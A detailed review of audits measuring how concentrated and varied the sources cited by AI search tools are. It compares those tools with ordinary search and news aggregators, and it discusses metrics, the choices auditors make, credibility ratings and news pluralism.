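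J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two lists of five sites with two in common score 2/8, or 0.25. Lists of unequal length can score low even when the longer list contains every site in the shorter one. If one engine cites three sites and another cites the same three plus nine more, the score is also 0.25. *Scoring With the Engine* (Tannenbaum, 2026) guards against this by also dividing the number of shared sources by the length of the shorter list, which would give 1 in this case, and by calculating how much overlap random picks would produce.

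Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to agreement near the top of the lists, but it can understate agreement between short lists. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) uses a version in which two identical lists of five sources score only 0.41, because the formula treats everything below fifth place as disagreement.

People who use different engines can read similar things even when the engines' sources overlap little. *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compared Baidu in Chinese with Google in Chinese and English. The lists of sites overlapped by only 1 to 3 percent, but answers to the same questions were fairly similar in meaning.

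### An auditor's choices

Yang used questions that real people had asked on a public website for comparing AI search models. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took theirs from two public collections of chatbot conversations, whose users skew towards people interested in technology. Invented questions give an auditor more control, but they may be ones that nobody would type in real life. Kerche and colleagues had a language model write a question about each of 1,901 news events in nine countries, and could then send each question in two languages and from two locations. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) used 11,500 queries, some written by Google's Gemini, partly to test whether keywords and full questions lead to different sources.

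The range of subjects matters as much as the origin of the questions. In the audit by Nguyen and colleagues, which asked twenty questions about mental health, ten domains received 43.6 percent of the English citations. In the product audit, which asked 117 questions about many kinds of product, the ten most frequent domains received 18.8 percent of ChatGPT's citations. Because the first audit asked fewer questions on a narrower subject, the difference is not evidence that assistants use a narrower range of sources for health than for shopping.

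Auditors also have to choose between the public app and the programming interface, or API, through which developers send questions to a model. The API is cheaper and reveals more about the search, but the results can be very different. In the mental health audit, ChatGPT cited 641 domains in English, while gpt-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model reached through the API, cited 21. The app's ten most cited domains had 52 percent of its citations, and the model's had 97 percent. One reason is that the model ran a search for only 19 percent of the English questions, compared with 99 percent when a request to list sources was added to the end. For Google and Perplexity, the app and API results were much closer.

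OpenAI doesn't reveal which model serves free users, so the gap may come from the model as well as from the app around it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues chose a model that probably matched the free version of ChatGPT more closely. The app and the API then had almost the same top-ten share, 18.8 and 18.2 percent, but they shared on average only 12 percent of their domains for the same question. An API audit may therefore be roughly right about how concentrated the app's sources are but wrong about which sites they are.

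A single run per question isn't enough to show which sources an engine uses. When Schulte and colleagues repeated questions within a day, the sources in two runs had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.32 to 0.43, depending on the subject. The similarity between runs on consecutive days was about the same, so most of the variation seems to come from chance in the systems rather than changes on the web. They recommend at least eight runs. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found that each platform has its own typical overlap between runs, from about 0.3 for Gemini to 0.5 for Perplexity, regardless of how many sources an answer cites. In the product audit, asking ChatGPT three times instead of once raised the number of domains per question from 2.65 to 5.56.

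Repeated questions can distort estimates of concentration if some recur more often than others, because the sources usually cited in answers to them are counted several times. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) analysed 55,393 searches that contained only 32,608 different queries. Giving each query equal weight barely changed its estimates of concentration, but repetition might affect a smaller audit more.

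The definition of a source can change the result even more. Li and colleagues counted three services under baidu.com (an encyclopedia, a question-and-answer site and a publishing platform) as separate sources. Baidu's most cited site already had 27 percent of the citations, and merging the three would have made Baidu's sourcing look even more concentrated. Sites can also be grouped by owner. If engine B's 100 sites belonged to five companies with 20 sites each, B's HHI by owner would be 2,000, the same as A's. But a single domain can also contain the work of many independent writers. Most audits count Reddit as one source, although thousands of unconnected people write the posts that assistants cite.

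### Pages read and pages cited

Most audits count citations because they are visible, but this leaves out pages that a system visits and doesn't cite. Strauss and colleagues, whose study Tannenbaum summarises, define the attribution gap as the number of relevant pages a system visits minus the number it cites. They measured it in about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. For a typical question, Gemini and Perplexity's models each visited about three relevant pages that they didn't cite. About 30 percent of all answers, and 92 percent of Gemini's, had no citations.

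OpenAI's models appeared to have almost no gap between the pages they read and the pages they cited, but probably only because their search logs left out pages they had read and not cited. About 7 percent of the pages they cited were missing from the logs. Either the models read those pages and the logs omitted them, or the models cited them from what they had learned in training. The gap also depended on the system's design. For each additional page visited, some systems added 0.19 citations and others 0.45, so developers could narrow the gap.

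Those models are old now, but newer ones still cite few of the pages they find. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that in September 2026, OpenAI's search tool returned an average of 37 pages per question through the API, and the answer cited about three. The model may have seen only a snippet of each of the other 34 and left most of them unused, so search logs can overstate what went into an answer.

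Citations usually undercount the sources that shaped an answer. A model can take a fact from one page and link to another that contains the same fact, or use a page to decide what to search for next. It can also rely on what it learned in training, which leaves no link. Auditors can also easily miss some links. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) note in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* that the ChatGPT app's side panel lists additional sources that the API doesn't return.

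The pages a model cites may differ from the pages it read, and it is hard to say which way this biases estimates of concentration. If models read many small sites but link to the famous ones, citation counts make the evidence behind the answers look narrower than it was. Citation counts would still be the right measure of which publishers get credit. Comparisons between systems are riskier. Kerche and colleagues counted the pages each system retrieved, except for OpenAI's model, where only the cited pages were available. Part of the difference between that model and the others may therefore come from what was counted.

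Clicks instead measure which sites people visit. They matter most to publishers, but they leave out everyone who reads an answer without clicking a link. Shi and colleagues found that only 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions included a visit to an outside website, though many sessions involved no search.

### Compared with what?

An effective number of 80 outlets means little until the auditor knows what another service would have shown. The Gini index has a built-in baseline of perfect equality, but this is an odd baseline for the web because an assistant would meet it by citing a medical encyclopedia and an abandoned blog equally often.

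Ordinary search results for the same questions are a better baseline, but they also vary. Kerche and colleagues kept the first ten results from each search engine. With all nine countries pooled, Google's results had an effective number of 76.5 news outlets for people searching from each country in its own language, and 124 for people searching in English from the United States. The language models' effective numbers changed much less between these groups. The models therefore looked narrower for English speakers largely because ordinary search returned a wider range of outlets for those users.

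The cut-off at ten results also affects the comparison, because ten links will usually include more sites than an answer with three citations, although few people open all ten. An auditor might compare all the links on both sides to measure what users could see, but would need click data from both to measure what they read. The fairest way to test whether the engine itself draws on only a few sites is to take the same number of links from each service, collected on the same day and counted in the same way.

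## Audits comparing AI search with ordinary search

Long before AI search existed, researchers debated whether search tools favour popular websites. *Googlearchy* (Hindman, Tsioutsiouliklis and Johnson, 2003), a study of political websites, argued that they do. People find websites by following links, and Google ranked pages partly by how many links pointed to them. A heavily linked site therefore gained visitors from both the links and its search ranking, and some of those visitors added links of their own.

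In *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) used traffic data to test whether search engines concentrate visits on popular sites. They calculated that a site with ten times as many incoming links would get about ten times the visits if people only followed links, and about sixty times the visits if people found everything through search engines. In the real data, it got only about six times as many. Search engines concentrated traffic less than feared because people search for specific things. A query about repairing one model of bicycle matches few pages, and the most famous websites are often not among them.

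Both arguments apply to AI search. An answer with four links might concentrate attention further on top-ranked sites, but a system that splits a question into several narrow queries might reach lesser-known sites.

### Fewer sites per answer, more sites overall

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) covers more engines than any other audit. It compares six AI engines (ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Grok, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Mode) with ordinary Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The queries were terms that trended in the United States in July and August 2025, related questions that Google suggested, and 2,281 controversial questions from Quora. The table compares this audit with five others.

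| Audit | AI engines | Questions | Baseline | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Six, 2025 | 55,936, mostly on trending topics | First page of Google and Bing | Domains per answer; Gini index | 3.4 against 7.3; lower Gini for AI |
| Kirsten and colleagues | AI Overviews and four others, September 2025 | 4,706 on politics, science, shopping and other subjects | Google's top 10 and top 100 | Share of AI Overviews' domains outside the baseline | 53% and 27% |
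| Aral and colleagues | AI Overviews, 2024 and 2025 | 11,372 in English, from up to 243 countries | Google's first page | Share of links to the 1,000 most popular sites | Higher for AI |
| *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* | AI Overviews and Gemini, December 2025 | 11,500 of nine types | Google's first page | Share of links to the 1,000 most popular sites | 36.5% and 27.9%, against 37.8% |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | AI Overviews, March and April 2026 | 55,393 trending searches | All links on Google's first page | Share of the 100 most cited sites | 57.1% against 72.3% |
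| Li and colleagues | Baidu's and Google's overviews, June and July 2026 | 500, in Chinese and English | None | Gini index | 0.895 for Baidu; 0.500 and 0.462 for Google |

In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, AI answers cited on average less than half as many domains as a page of ordinary search results. The number varied widely by engine, with 82 percent of Grok's answers and 38 percent of Gemini's citing no website. Across all answers, however, every AI engine had a lower Gini index than Google or Bing, meaning its citations were more evenly spread.

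This second finding is weaker than it looks. When the team resampled the queries to check for chance, only Gemini and Grok differed clearly from both ordinary engines. ChatGPT differed from Google but not from Bing, and the other three differed from neither. Gemini and Grok also made the fewest citations, which can lower the Gini index by itself. An engine that makes few citations will cite most of its sites only once, which gives an index close to perfect equality. The team suggests low citation counts may explain part of the difference.

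*Measuring Google AI Overviews* has firmer evidence of breadth, because it reports the share of citations that went to the most cited sites. But the ordinary results in this audit were unusual. Each first page had about 32 links, and half of all the links went to social media, video and forum sites such as Facebook, YouTube and Reddit, compared with 14 percent of the citations in AI Overviews. The five most frequent sites received 47 percent of the links on ordinary results pages and 20 percent of the citations in AI Overviews. When those five are excluded on each side, the next 95 sites received 48 percent of the remaining links and 46 percent of the remaining citations. AI Overviews therefore looked less concentrated almost entirely because so many of the links on Google's results pages went to a few platforms.

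Citing many sites also doesn't guarantee drawing on many people who know the subject. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The engines cited a fairly small set of domains repeatedly and a very large number only rarely. Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, classified about 16 percent of the cited pages as AI-generated, with the highest share on environmental questions. Such pages add to the number of rarely cited sites but may only repeat what other sites say. The audit did not include ordinary search, so Google's results may contain just as many AI-generated pages.

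### Different pages from Google's

In all the audits, AI search cited many pages that ordinary search would not have shown the user. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53 percent of the domains cited in AI Overviews were outside Google's top ten. About half a year later, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* used different questions and found 52 percent. It also found that 30 percent of the cited domains appeared nowhere on the first page.

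*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* compared exact pages and found an average Jaccard similarity of 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results. Two lists of nine pages with that similarity would share about three. The similarity between AI Overviews and Gemini was even lower, at 0.11, although Google makes both and builds AI Overviews on a version of Gemini.

Zhang and colleagues pooled the results of six AI search engines and compared them with the pooled results of two ordinary ones. Of all the domains, 37 percent appeared only in AI results, 38 percent in both, and the remaining quarter only in ordinary results. The comparison favours AI search, because six engines of any kind will turn up sites that two others miss. Copilot alone supplied nearly half of the AI citations.

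Low overlap with Google is also normal for a rival search engine. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* reports a rank-biased overlap of 0.14 between Google's and Bing's ordinary results, lower than the 0.23 between Google's results and its AI Overviews. People who move from Google to an AI engine will see different sites, as they would if they moved to Bing, but this alone doesn't show that the AI engine's selection is narrower.

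AI search is also less consistent than ordinary search. Kirsten and colleagues found that its links changed more over two months, though updates to Google's software could partly explain this. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found the same pattern when it ran the same 100 queries twice at the same time. The two sets of pages had a Jaccard similarity of 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Trivial changes in wording, such as "what's" for "what is", reduced the rank-biased overlap from 0.69 to 0.49 for AI Overviews and from 0.86 to 0.74 for ordinary search.

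This instability helps explain how AI search can cite few sources in each answer but many across all its answers. If an engine cites a different five pages each time someone asks about the car ban, its citations will cover many sites in total, but each answer will show a resident only five pages.

### Why the audits disagree about the long tail

Aral and colleagues found that AI Overviews linked more often than ordinary results to the 1,000 most popular websites, and less often to other sites. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found the opposite, though the gap was only 1.3 percentage points. Kirsten and colleagues also found the opposite, with the top 1,000 sites' share at 34 percent for AI Overviews and 38 percent for ordinary search.

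Differences in engine or date can't explain much of this. All three audits examined AI Overviews, and Kirsten and colleagues ran theirs in September 2025, weeks before Aral and colleagues collected most of their results.

Search location is a more likely explanation. Aral and colleagues sent the same English queries from 243 countries, while the main results of the other two audits come from the United States. In a small country, ordinary results might include local websites that few people elsewhere visit, while the AI Overview relies on internationally known ones. AI search would then look worse for the long tail in most of the 243 countries, even if it did not in the United States. Kirsten and colleagues found only minor differences between the United States and Germany, which counts slightly against this explanation, but Germany has many websites of its own. The 2.8 million results that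 Aral and colleagues collected are also not fully independent, because they come from 11,372 queries repeated many times.

The teams also measured popularity differently. Aral and colleagues used a list from the network company Cisco, which ranks domains by how often devices on its network look up their addresses, so an app that contacts a server in the background counts even if nobody visits a website. The others used Tranco, which researchers built from several lists to make it harder to manipulate. A site could easily be in the top thousand on one list and not on the other. Aral and colleagues checked that their other results held with different writing styles, language models and topic labels, but those checks did not include a second popularity list.

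How a study averages its results may also matter. Aral and colleagues calculated the share of popular sites for each question in each country, then averaged those shares. By that measure, AI Overviews cited a smaller share of sites outside Cisco's top million than ordinary results did. But in the overall figures in their supplement, 23.3 percent of AI Overviews' domains were missing from the list, against 21.2 percent for ordinary results. These results can both hold because the two measures weight the data differently. If the overall figures count each domain once, a famous site that appears in thousands of answers counts only as much as an obscure one that appears in one. If they count every link, answers with many links count for more than they do in the average. Either way, AI Overviews could show the typical user a smaller share of obscure sites even though such sites make up a slightly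 larger share of its sources overall.

The gap in site popularity between AI search and ordinary search can also depend on how many links an auditor counts. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, AI Overviews and ordinary results linked to almost equally popular sites when all links were counted. Among first links, 53 percent of Google's ordinary results went to the top thousand sites, compared with 40 percent for AI Overviews and 33 percent for Gemini. Ordinary search puts the best-known sites first, where most people click, so its users may read a narrower range of sites than the full list offers.

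Other gaps are larger than the one between AI Overviews and ordinary search. Zhang and colleagues report the median Tranco rank of the domains each engine returned, where a higher number means a less popular site. ChatGPT's was 713 and Google's 746, while Gemini's and Copilot's were both above 3,800. Bing's was 2,412, so an audit's result can depend on which search engine is the baseline. Perplexity and AI Mode returned more popular sites than Bing but less popular ones than Google. Only about half of the domains appear on the Tranco list, so these medians leave out the most obscure sites. Kirsten and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4o with optional search cited more popular sites than Google did, with a median rank of 1,124 against 2,352, while Perplexity's median was 5,647. This evidence gives little support to a general claim that AI search helps or hurts less popular sites.

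### Why they disagree about credibility

Aral and colleagues also found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sources and more low-credibility ones than ordinary search. *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, however, found that the sources cited in AI Overviews were more credible than those on the rest of the page. It scored domains from 0 to 1 with an index that combines several expert and crowd ratings, in which Reuters gets 1 and Facebook 0.407.

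The choice of ratings alone can't explain the conflict. Aral and colleagues used Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets and other media. The later audit included a repeat analysis using factuality ratings from the same website, and AI Overviews still scored higher. A third set of ratings gave the same result, and a fourth showed a small difference in the other direction that could have been chance.

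The baseline explains more. The later audit compared AI Overviews with ordinary results at several cut-offs, each time for the same queries:

| Ordinary links included | Ordinary results | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| First 3 | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| First 5 | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| First 10 | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole first page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

AI Overviews' scores vary slightly because each row includes only queries with rated links in both the AI Overview and the ordinary results. The ordinary results become less credible further down the page, where social media links lower the average. Someone who used to open only the first link would have found slightly more credible sites than an AI Overview cites, while someone who read the entire page would have found much less credible ones. All the gaps except the last are small.

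Media Bias/Fact Check has high, medium and low credibility tiers, but Aral and colleagues merged the lower two and called the result low. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, which used queries about what American politicians were known for, gives separate figures. Sites in the medium or low tier made up 11.4 percent of AI Overviews' rated sources and 10.6 percent of ordinary search's, but sites in the low tier alone made up only 0.5 and 0.2 percent. If the proportions are similar in the larger audit, most of its "low-credibility" sources are in the medium tier.

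Wikipedia could have a large effect on any such comparison. In the ratings that Zhang and colleagues used, it scores −0.9 on a scale from −10 to 10, though many readers would consider an encyclopedia article a reasonable source for a simple fact. Wikipedia made up 41 percent of Gemini's rated citations, which is largely why Gemini had the lowest credibility score of the eight engines. Four of the other five AI engines scored between Google and Bing.

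Finally, most websites have no rating. Aral and colleagues could match only about a fifth of the domains to ratings, and the later audit had scores for 60 percent of the citations in AI Overviews and 49 percent of the first-page links. The website of a hospital, a city council or a bicycle repair shop may have no rating. The questions differed too, since about half of the trending searches in the later audit were about sport. The evidence doesn't support a general claim that AI Overviews send people to worse sites, but we can learn little from it about the obscure sites that supporters of source diversity want assistants to cite.

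### Whether the content is narrower too

Aral and colleagues also found less variety in the content of AI Overviews. On average, the sentences of an overview were closer to each other in meaning than the snippets on a results page were. The gap remained after a program had paraphrased both kinds of text, so it wasn't only due to an overview having one writer and a results page having ten. But sentences that together answer one question will usually be closer in meaning than snippets from ten separate pages, some of which may not address the question.

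Kirsten and colleagues found that AI search covered roughly as many concepts as ordinary search, except on the tenth of queries where the engines agreed least. Many of these queries were vague or garbled, such as "when is a gene". On this tenth, ordinary results covered 67 percent of the concepts and AI Overviews covered 55 percent. A written answer tends to address only one reading of an unclear question, while ten links can cover several.

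AI answers can also favor one side of a debate. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* included 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to slow global warming. A third of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no, compared with 6 percent of Gemini's answers. Some of these answers presented the other side further down.

The audit of Baidu and Google by Li and colleagues shows that AI overviews can be similar in content even when the sources they cite differ greatly. In Chinese, Baidu's overviews cited 443 sites and Google's cited 2,843, and Baidu spread its citations far less evenly. Yet the two companies' Chinese answers were slightly closer in meaning (median similarity 0.813, where 1 is the maximum) than Google's answers in Chinese and English (0.791). One likely reason is that 325 of the 500 questions were about general knowledge, such as where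 the Amur leopard lives, and almost any competent source would give the same answer. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that different sources led to the same answer in any particular case, because they measured the overlap in sites across all answers but the similarity in meaning question by question.

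## Audits of the news sources that assistants cite

Newspapers can differ widely over what a budget means for pensioners or whether a protest matters, so an assistant's answer about the news can change with the outlet it uses. Concern about pluralism is therefore strongest for news, and several teams have counted news citations separately from other citations.

### Google's news results before AI search

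News search was already concentrated before chatbots could browse the web. Trielli and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Search as News Curator*, audited Top Stories, the box of news articles on many Google results pages. Over a month in late 2017, they picked 188 search terms about politics, the economy and other serious news, and recorded the three visible articles once a minute for 24 hours. Twenty sources accounted for more than half of all appearances. According to a summary in the journalism magazine CJR, CNN, The New York Times and The Washington Post alone had 23 percent, and the top fifth of the 678 sources had 86 percent. Some search terms brought up a fair range of outlets and others very few.

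*Auditing local news presence on Google News* (Fischer, Jaidka and Lelkes, 2020) draws on 12.29 million responses to Google News searches covering every county in the United States. According to the University of Pennsylvania's Penn Today, the researchers concluded that Google News favours national outlets over local ones, even when people search for local topics. The study reported a Gini index of 0.825.

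Magnusson (2021), a Google economist writing in a personal capacity, disputed that figure in *Local News in Google News*, pointing out that it treats a Sacramento newspaper's absence from searches about Boston's weather as inequality. Calculating the index for each county and then averaging lowered it to 0.69. When Magnusson also calculated it separately for each topic, the average fell from 0.668 to 0.289 for local subjects such as traffic and school boards, and from 0.807 to 0.456 for general ones such as immigration.

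Magnusson's calculation is closer to what a reader in one county sees, though it leaves out any outlet that never appeared there. The original is closer to how Google divides attention among the country's outlets. In that calculation, a paper that appears in one county can't compete with CNN, which can appear in all of them. This distinction matters for AI search because most audits of assistants pool their citations, as Fischer and colleagues pooled their results.

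### What AI models cite in real conversations

Yang analyzed 24,069 conversations that people had with 12 search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between March and May 2025. The answers contained 366,087 citations, 9 percent of them to news outlets.

| | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News citations | 7,643 | 5,396 | 19,826 |
| News outlets cited | 707 | 881 | 1,430 |
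| Most cited outlet | Reuters, 22.8% | indiatimes.com, 4.3% | BBC, 3.2% |
| Share of the 20 most cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| Gini index | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |

OpenAI's models were the most concentrated on both measures. The news agencies Reuters and the Associated Press together received 35 percent of those models' news citations. Perplexity's top 20 outlets had a smaller share than Google's, but Perplexity's Gini index was higher.

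Yang attributes this to the long tail of outlets that Perplexity's models cited only once or twice. Such a tail can raise the Gini index even while the top outlets' share of citations falls. For example, if a model cites 20 outlets ten times each, its index is 0. If it then cites 20 more outlets once each, the top 20's share falls from 100 to 91 percent, but the index rises to 0.41 because half the outlets now have far fewer citations than the other half. Perplexity's models also made almost four times as many news citations as Google's, which allowed a wider gap between their most-cited outlets and those cited once.

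The HHI avoids this problem, since rarely cited outlets add almost nothing to it. Yang doesn't report it, but we can estimate it from the shares of the top 20 outlets. The estimate for OpenAI's models is about 800, which is what it would be if they cited about 12 outlets equally often. For Google's and Perplexity's models it is below 125, which corresponds to at least 80 equally cited outlets for each company.

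OpenAI's models also gave users few links, averaging fewer than two citations of any kind per answer, compared with more than nine for Perplexity's. If an answer had a single link to a news outlet, there was about a one in three chance that it led to one of the two agencies. However, some users who got an agency link might have read the same report on a newspaper's site if they had searched on Google.

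Yang did not put the questions to an ordinary search engine. The top 20 outlets' share in Google's Top Stories, just over half, lies between OpenAI's 67 percent and the other two figures, but that audit covered only serious American news. Yang's users came from many countries and asked about everything from share prices to comic-book villains. That mix should spread citations over more outlets, so OpenAI's figure is more striking than the comparison suggests, and the two lower figures may not mean that those assistants concentrate citations less than Google does.

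### The same topics in Google News

Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, used Google News as a baseline. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they looked up 24 topics there, from the Gaza war to sea-level rise, and asked three models for the ten latest news articles on each.

| | Links returned | Different sites | Average sites per topic |
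|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 |

The clearest evidence of narrowness in these audits comes from GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model. For the same days and topics, it returned nearly as many links as Google News but from fewer than half as many sites. Claude also linked to fewer sites per topic than Google News, by a margin too large to be chance. Gemini linked to fewer as well, but that difference might have been due to chance. Only GPT-4o mini spread its links significantly less evenly across sites than Google News, as measured by the Gini index.

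GPT-4o mini gave mostly the same links when Minici and colleagues repeated a question. Two lists for the same question typically had a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, well above what other auditors found. Describing the reader as old or young, rich or poor, male or female, and on the left or the right made no significant difference in any of the 16 combinations.

The outlets on the narrower lists were no less reliable overall. By Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, GPT-4o mini's outlets were clearly more factual than those in Google News, Gemini's were about the same, and Claude's were slightly less factual. All three models did better than Google News when judged by Wikipedia editors' list of reliable sources. Claude also cited official bodies and campaign groups, such as the White House and Human Rights Watch, more often. These are first-hand sources, but they often have a stake in the story, and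 readers may need a newspaper to point that out.

Google News is a demanding baseline because its purpose is to collect stories from many outlets. Few people ask a chatbot for a list of ten articles, and the audit didn't cover sport or local news. All three models are now old. The audit shows that a model can draw on a much narrower range of outlets than a news aggregator does on the same task, but a current assistant that runs several searches might draw on a wider range.

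### British news

In October and November 2025, IPPR put 100 AI-generated queries about British news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Tobitt reports that each tool's most-cited outlet received, on average, 34 percent of its citations to journalism. The BBC led in AI Overviews (41 percent) and Perplexity (31 percent), and the Guardian led in Gemini (37 percent) and ChatGPT (27 percent). The leading outlet had, on average, four times as many links as the runner-up.

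The figures are rough because the samples are small. Only about 40 percent of the roughly 2,500 links went to journalism, an average of about 250 per tool, and Google produced an AI Overview for only 61 of the queries. A few more questions about football or the royal family could have changed these shares by several points, but an outlet with a fourfold lead would probably still have ranked first.

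The Guardian had 27 percent of ChatGPT's news links but appeared in 58 percent of its answers, so readers often saw it next to other outlets. The outlets that rarely appeared are better evidence of how diverse the viewpoints were. The Telegraph appeared in 4 percent of ChatGPT's answers, GB News in 3 percent, the Sun in 1 percent and the Daily Mail in none. All four are on the political right, and together they reach a large part of the British public. A user could still have read their arguments in a Guardian or Reuters article, but seldom from a writer who agreed with them.

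OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "draws from a broad range of publicly available sources", according to City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*. That may be true without contradicting IPPR, since a tool can use hundreds of sites and still point a quarter of its news links to one of them.

Nielsen compared these figures with British data from 2017, using HHI values for each tool's top ten news brands. All four AI tools were more concentrated than direct visits to news sites, which were the most concentrated route to online news at the time. This is surprising because direct visits are driven by habit. Millions of people open the BBC's website every day without considering another, whereas an assistant could choose a different outlet for each question.

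Nielsen had to compare test queries with the habits of real readers, which could exaggerate the gap. Real readers follow small clubs, local courts and niche hobbies, which lead them to many different sites. A hundred generated queries include few such subjects, and an assistant can answer most of the rest from the BBC and the Guardian. The British news market may also have changed in eight years.

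### Clicks from AI platforms to media sites

*LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) measured traffic instead of citations. It used estimates from the data company Semrush of the visits that five AI platforms and ordinary search sent to 8,082 domains rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. In 2025, the HHI of these visits was 57 for ordinary search. It was 166 for Grok, the least concentrated AI platform, and 475 for Perplexity, the most concentrated. Those values are equivalent to visits spread evenly across about 175 domains for ordinary search, 60 for Grok and 21 for Perplexity.

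Even Perplexity's HHI is far below the values for IPPR's data. The HHI is at least the square of any one outlet's share, so the BBC's 31 percent of Perplexity's British news links in that data means an HHI of at least 961. For AI Overviews, the BBC's 41 percent share means at least 1,681.

Most of this difference comes from what each study pooled. IPPR's queries were all for a British news reader, and two outlets suit almost any of them. Zhou and colleagues counted visits to newspapers, television stations, medical journals and charities, whatever the user had asked. An outlet can dominate one subject and still be a small part of such a pool. If British news made up a fifth of the visits and one outlet got 34 percent of that fifth, the outlet would have 6.8 percent of the whole pool and add 46 points to the HHI, compared with 1,156 in a pool of only British news. Clicks may also spread differently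 from citations, because users choose which links to follow.

The concentration levels therefore can't be compared across the two studies, but each can be compared with the baseline in its own study. In the traffic data, AI platforms were three to eight times as concentrated as ordinary search, and Nielsen's comparison shows a difference in the same direction. Zhou and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they used the same domains, year and kind of data for AI platforms and search. However, their visit counts are Semrush estimates, which are less certain for platforms that send little traffic.

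Their result seems to conflict with Shi and colleagues' finding that American households' visits from Google were more concentrated than those from ChatGPT. But Shi and colleagues counted websites of every kind, and people often use Google to reach a few huge sites, such as YouTube or Amazon, which would raise Google's HHI. Zhou and colleagues included only rated media and similar organisations, which removes most of this effect. ChatGPT quite possibly spreads people more widely than Google over the web as a whole but less widely over news and other media.

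Perplexity had the smallest top-20 share of news citations in Yang's data but the most concentrated traffic here. It may cite many outlets while its users mostly click on the well-known ones. The studies also covered different sites, and Yang's models were developer versions, not the public app. Perplexity's traffic has also become more concentrated, with its HHI rising from about 260 in December 2022, when the data begin, to about 590 at the end of 2025.

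The AI platforms sent people to more factual sites than ordinary search did. Their traffic averaged between 1.68 and 2.18 on Media Bias/Fact Check's scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 10 (worst), while ordinary search averaged 2.50. Perplexity had the best score and the highest concentration, and Grok had the worst score of the five and the lowest concentration. Five platforms are too few to establish a trade-off between breadth and quality, but the pattern matches Yang's finding for OpenAI's models.

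Part of the higher quality comes from a shift away from newspapers, which are also among the publishers most likely to block AI crawlers. Newspapers received 23.6 percent of visits from ordinary search but only 6 to 13 percent of visits from AI platforms. Academic journals received 1.7 percent from search and 10 to 16 percent from AI platforms, and the share of foundations and other organisations doubled or tripled. A journal article may well be better for someone who asks about a vaccine, but journals don't cover local news such as last night's city council decision, so these averages are weak evidence about the quality of the news that people reached.

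### News from the user's own country

An assistant can cite many outlets and still leave out those from the user's own country. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und (Un-)Sichtbarkeit des Journalismus*, a University of Zurich study, Vogler, Udris and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT and Perplexity 84 questions about current events in German and French, running each several times. ChatGPT's answers linked to 429 domains and Perplexity's to 442.

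For questions about Switzerland, Swiss media were the most common type of source, with 37 percent of ChatGPT's citations and 47 percent of Perplexity's. The public broadcaster's sites received about a third of the citations to Swiss media, and the most cited single site, srf.ch, received 15 percent on ChatGPT and 22 percent on Perplexity. These citations were much less concentrated than those IPPR found for Britain.

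Some important outlets were still nearly absent. Vogler and colleagues counted two citations of the Neue Zürcher Zeitung and one of Le Temps, which both score very highly in the Zurich institute's own quality ratings. The free paper 20 Minuten has the most widely used news site in both language regions but was not among ChatGPT's 20 most cited Swiss outlets.

When a question did not mention Switzerland, Swiss media received less than 5 percent of the citations on either assistant. ChatGPT relied heavily on British and American sources even though the questions were in German or French. When asked what the Swiss army would spend extra money on, it linked to Reuters, the Associated Press, the Financial Times, the Independent and a British trade website, all of which report on Switzerland from outside. Perplexity mostly cited sources from France for questions in French and sources from Germany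 for questions in German. Both patterns are a problem for a small country that shares its languages with larger neighbours, because a Swiss user who asks for "the most important news today" will mostly get news selected by foreign outlets.

### Whether differences between assistants widen the range

The most recent audit, *Inside AI's election news diet*, found that assistants cite very different sources from one another. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 US Senate races every day for the 18 days before the November election, and collected more than 15,750 answers. When two models answered the same question on the same day, their answers usually shared fewer than 10 percent of their sources.

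Some of that difference is chance, but in other audits repeated runs of one system usually shared a third or more of their sources, so the models do seem to cite systematically different sources. Each model cited a different news outlet most often: the Associated Press for OpenAI's GPT, Yahoo for Claude, the public broadcaster PBS for Gemini and The New York Times for Grok.

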